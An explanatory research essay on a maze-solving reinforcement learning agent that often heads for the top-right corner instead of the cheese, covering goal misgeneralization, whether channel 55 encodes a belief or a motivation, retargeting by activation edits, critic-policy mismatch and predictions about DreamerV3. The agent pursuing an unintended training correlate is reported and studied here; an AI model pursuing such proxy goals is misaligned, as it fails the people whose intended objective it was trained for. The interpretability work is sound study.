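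Choices at decision squares can't show whether the mouse changes its priorities partway through a maze, because each maze has only one such choice. If the mouse turns towards the cheese in one maze and towards the corner in the next, we can say that the cheese was worth more than the corner in the first maze and less in the second. A utility function could even set the cheese's value at the start of each maze from the three distances in the regression. This would be an odd function, but an agent following it would never change its priorities partway through a maze.

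To find inconsistency, we have to compare the mouse's choices on different squares of the same maze, which vector fields show as arrows. If the arrows in the corridor between the decision square and the cheese point towards the cheese at one end and back towards the decision square at the other, two fixed goals can explain that, since each end is nearer to a different target. If the arrows point towards each other instead, the mouse gets stuck between them, and fixed values for the cheese and the corner can't explain why it would stay on a square with neither.

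The arrows in seeds 0 and 22 meet in dead ends. Either something about those dead ends attracts the mouse, or the policy's moves aren't directed at any destination. A program could follow the most likely moves through thousands of mazes and count how often the path ends somewhere other than the cheese or the corner.

We can invent a utility function after the fact for almost any behaviour, so even a high count wouldn't prove that none fits. Grietzer thinks it's clear that no reasonable utility function describes this agent perfectly. The disagreement is about which description approximates the agent best.

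### Rules without goals

Perhaps we don't need goals to explain the mouse's behaviour. Some channels near the end of the network make moves such as "up" and "right" more likely, and the mouse's destination may be just the combined effect of many such channels.

Rules that used only the mouse's immediate surroundings would fail quickly. The mouse reaches distant cheese in unfamiliar mazes, and the length of a corridor affects its first turn, many squares before it reaches the corridor's end. The retargeting experiments are stronger evidence, because changing one activation in channel 55 can draw the mouse to the matching part of the maze by a route that depends on the walls. "The mouse goes to the marked place" describes many different routes, and it's hard to see how a list of local reactions could describe them as briefly.

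There is less evidence of this kind for the corner. Nobody has found a channel that moves the mouse's top-right destination in the same way, and one hand-made maze in which the mouse steps left to approach the corner is weak evidence. For now, calling the cheese a goal seems better justified than calling the corner one.

Something can also influence an agent's moves without being its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model had to reach a goal square in a grid that also contained a useless key. Its suboptimal moves went towards the key 75% of the time, but it picked up the key in only 17% of runs and still reached the goal in 98.9% of them.

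The same study warns that a lack of skill can look like a lack of interest. The 5×5 agent rarely had to travel far down or left in training, so it may detect distant cheese but be bad at working out the route. Measuring the first move at the decision square doesn't separate the two explanations, because a mouse that can't find the route may take the wrong turn there too. One check would be to block the corridor to the corner. If the mouse then reached distant cheese easily, a lack of skill wouldn't explain why it normally passes that cheese by.

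There is also little reason to expect a single utility function in the network. The part most like one is the critic, the output that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun agent's critic on 950 images and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it, so the policy was not maximizing the value that its own critic assigned.

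Forecasters disagreed about whether the maze network would show the same split. D was 85% confident that the policy's favourite move would match the critic's at least three-quarters of the time at decision squares, while B was 20% confident. Ulisse Mini worked on measuring this agreement, and the team said it hoped to release the results later.

### Is channel 55 a belief or a motivation?

The team first described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, arguing that this belief is the obvious thing to change when the cheese moves.

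Turner replied that any motivation must eventually consist of operations that aren't motivations themselves. Turner uses "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the whole part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, which is the cheese's position if there is cheese. Channel 55 belongs to this part, so editing the channel changes the motivation. Another reply gave a more specific reason. Channels 42 and 88 also carry the cheese's position, but each seems to start a separate computation that favours the cheese under slightly different conditions.

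The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simpler operations but thought that distinguishing beliefs from values still mattered in practice. A false belief about the cheese affects this mouse predictably. A smarter agent with complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways, so editing its beliefs wouldn't control it reliably, while editing its values might. Turner agreed that retargeting isn't a practical way to control advanced AI and was more interested in how training builds motivations.

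For channel 55 on its own, "belief" seems the better word. The channel tracks cheese in the bottom-right corner even though the mouse often ignores cheese there, so the signal can be present when the mouse isn't pursuing the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector also makes the mouse behave much as if the cheese were gone, and adding it doesn't make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. The different effects of channels 42 and 55 do little to weaken this interpretation, because later layers could use two copies of the same information in different ways.

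The distinction between belief and motivation is hard to test in this network because it uses the cheese's position for only one purpose. Researchers could add a second by training a copy of the network to avoid the cheese. If channel 55 still tracked the cheese in that copy, and later layers turned its signal into moves away from the cheese, the channel would clearly encode a belief and the motivation would be in the later layers.

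Forecaster D had noticed the ambiguity in advance. The team had asked whether some influences on the agent's decisions would be stored in an obviously interpretable way. D put the probability at about 99% if early detection of the cheese counted, and 15% if the question meant the inputs to the network's final layers.

### Would a stronger learner just find the cheese?

A reader commenting on Grietzer's statistical analysis suggested that the mixed behaviour might reflect a weak agent. With a better architecture and enough training, a network might learn an explicit search method such as A*, which finds shortest paths, and get the cheese much more often. The reader expected single-goal descriptions to become simpler and more accurate as agents improve.

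Turner thought the network was already strong enough. It gets the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer learned to do the same. Mini had retrained networks of the same design and found similar behaviour. Turner agreed that convolutional networks are badly suited to search, but denied that an agent needs one fixed objective to act on the consequences it expects.

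The reader then proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. If it trained in the 5×5 agent's mazes, how often would it get the cheese when the cheese could be anywhere? The baseline was the 69% that the team had first reported for the 5×5 agent:

| DreamerV3's success in test mazes | The reader | Turner |
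| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 69% | Expected it | Would not be especially surprised |
| Above 90% | Would bet at even odds | Would be "somewhat surprised" |
| Above 99% | About 20% | Would be "very surprised" |

Turner offered to study the algorithm and give numerical odds, but none appear in the exchange. The two also disagreed less than it seems, since both thought DreamerV3 might beat the 5×5 agent but would probably still miss some of the cheese.

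Either result is plausible. DreamerV3 learns to predict reward, and in the 5×5 agent's mazes only the cheese brings any, so its predictions might carry over to cheese in new places. But it chooses moves with a trained policy rather than by searching through possible routes, and that policy would have been trained only in imagined versions of mazes with cheese near the corner. Like the 5×5 agent, it would have had little reason to learn what to do when the cheese is far from the corner.

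Nobody seems to have published this test. DreamerV3's developers trained it on the 16 Procgen games, but in the standard maze game the cheese can be anywhere during training, so those results don't bear on the prediction.

The reader also predicted that small changes to the training mazes would be enough to produce a pure cheese-seeker. The suggested changes were to add a second 5×5 region at the bottom right or to use 25 fixed squares scattered around the maze. Turner expected many small changes to make little difference but thought the scattered squares had a good chance of working. Turner's first guess was that an agent trained with two regions would end up far to the right, either high or low, when it missed the cheese.

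Later evidence partly supports the reader's view. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents trained with the ordinary algorithm stopped heading for the corner once about 10% of their mazes had cheese away from it, although the type of network stayed the same. Those mazes differed from Procgen's, so the result may not fully carry over. Training a new Procgen agent with cheese in the 25 scattered squares would test the prediction directly.
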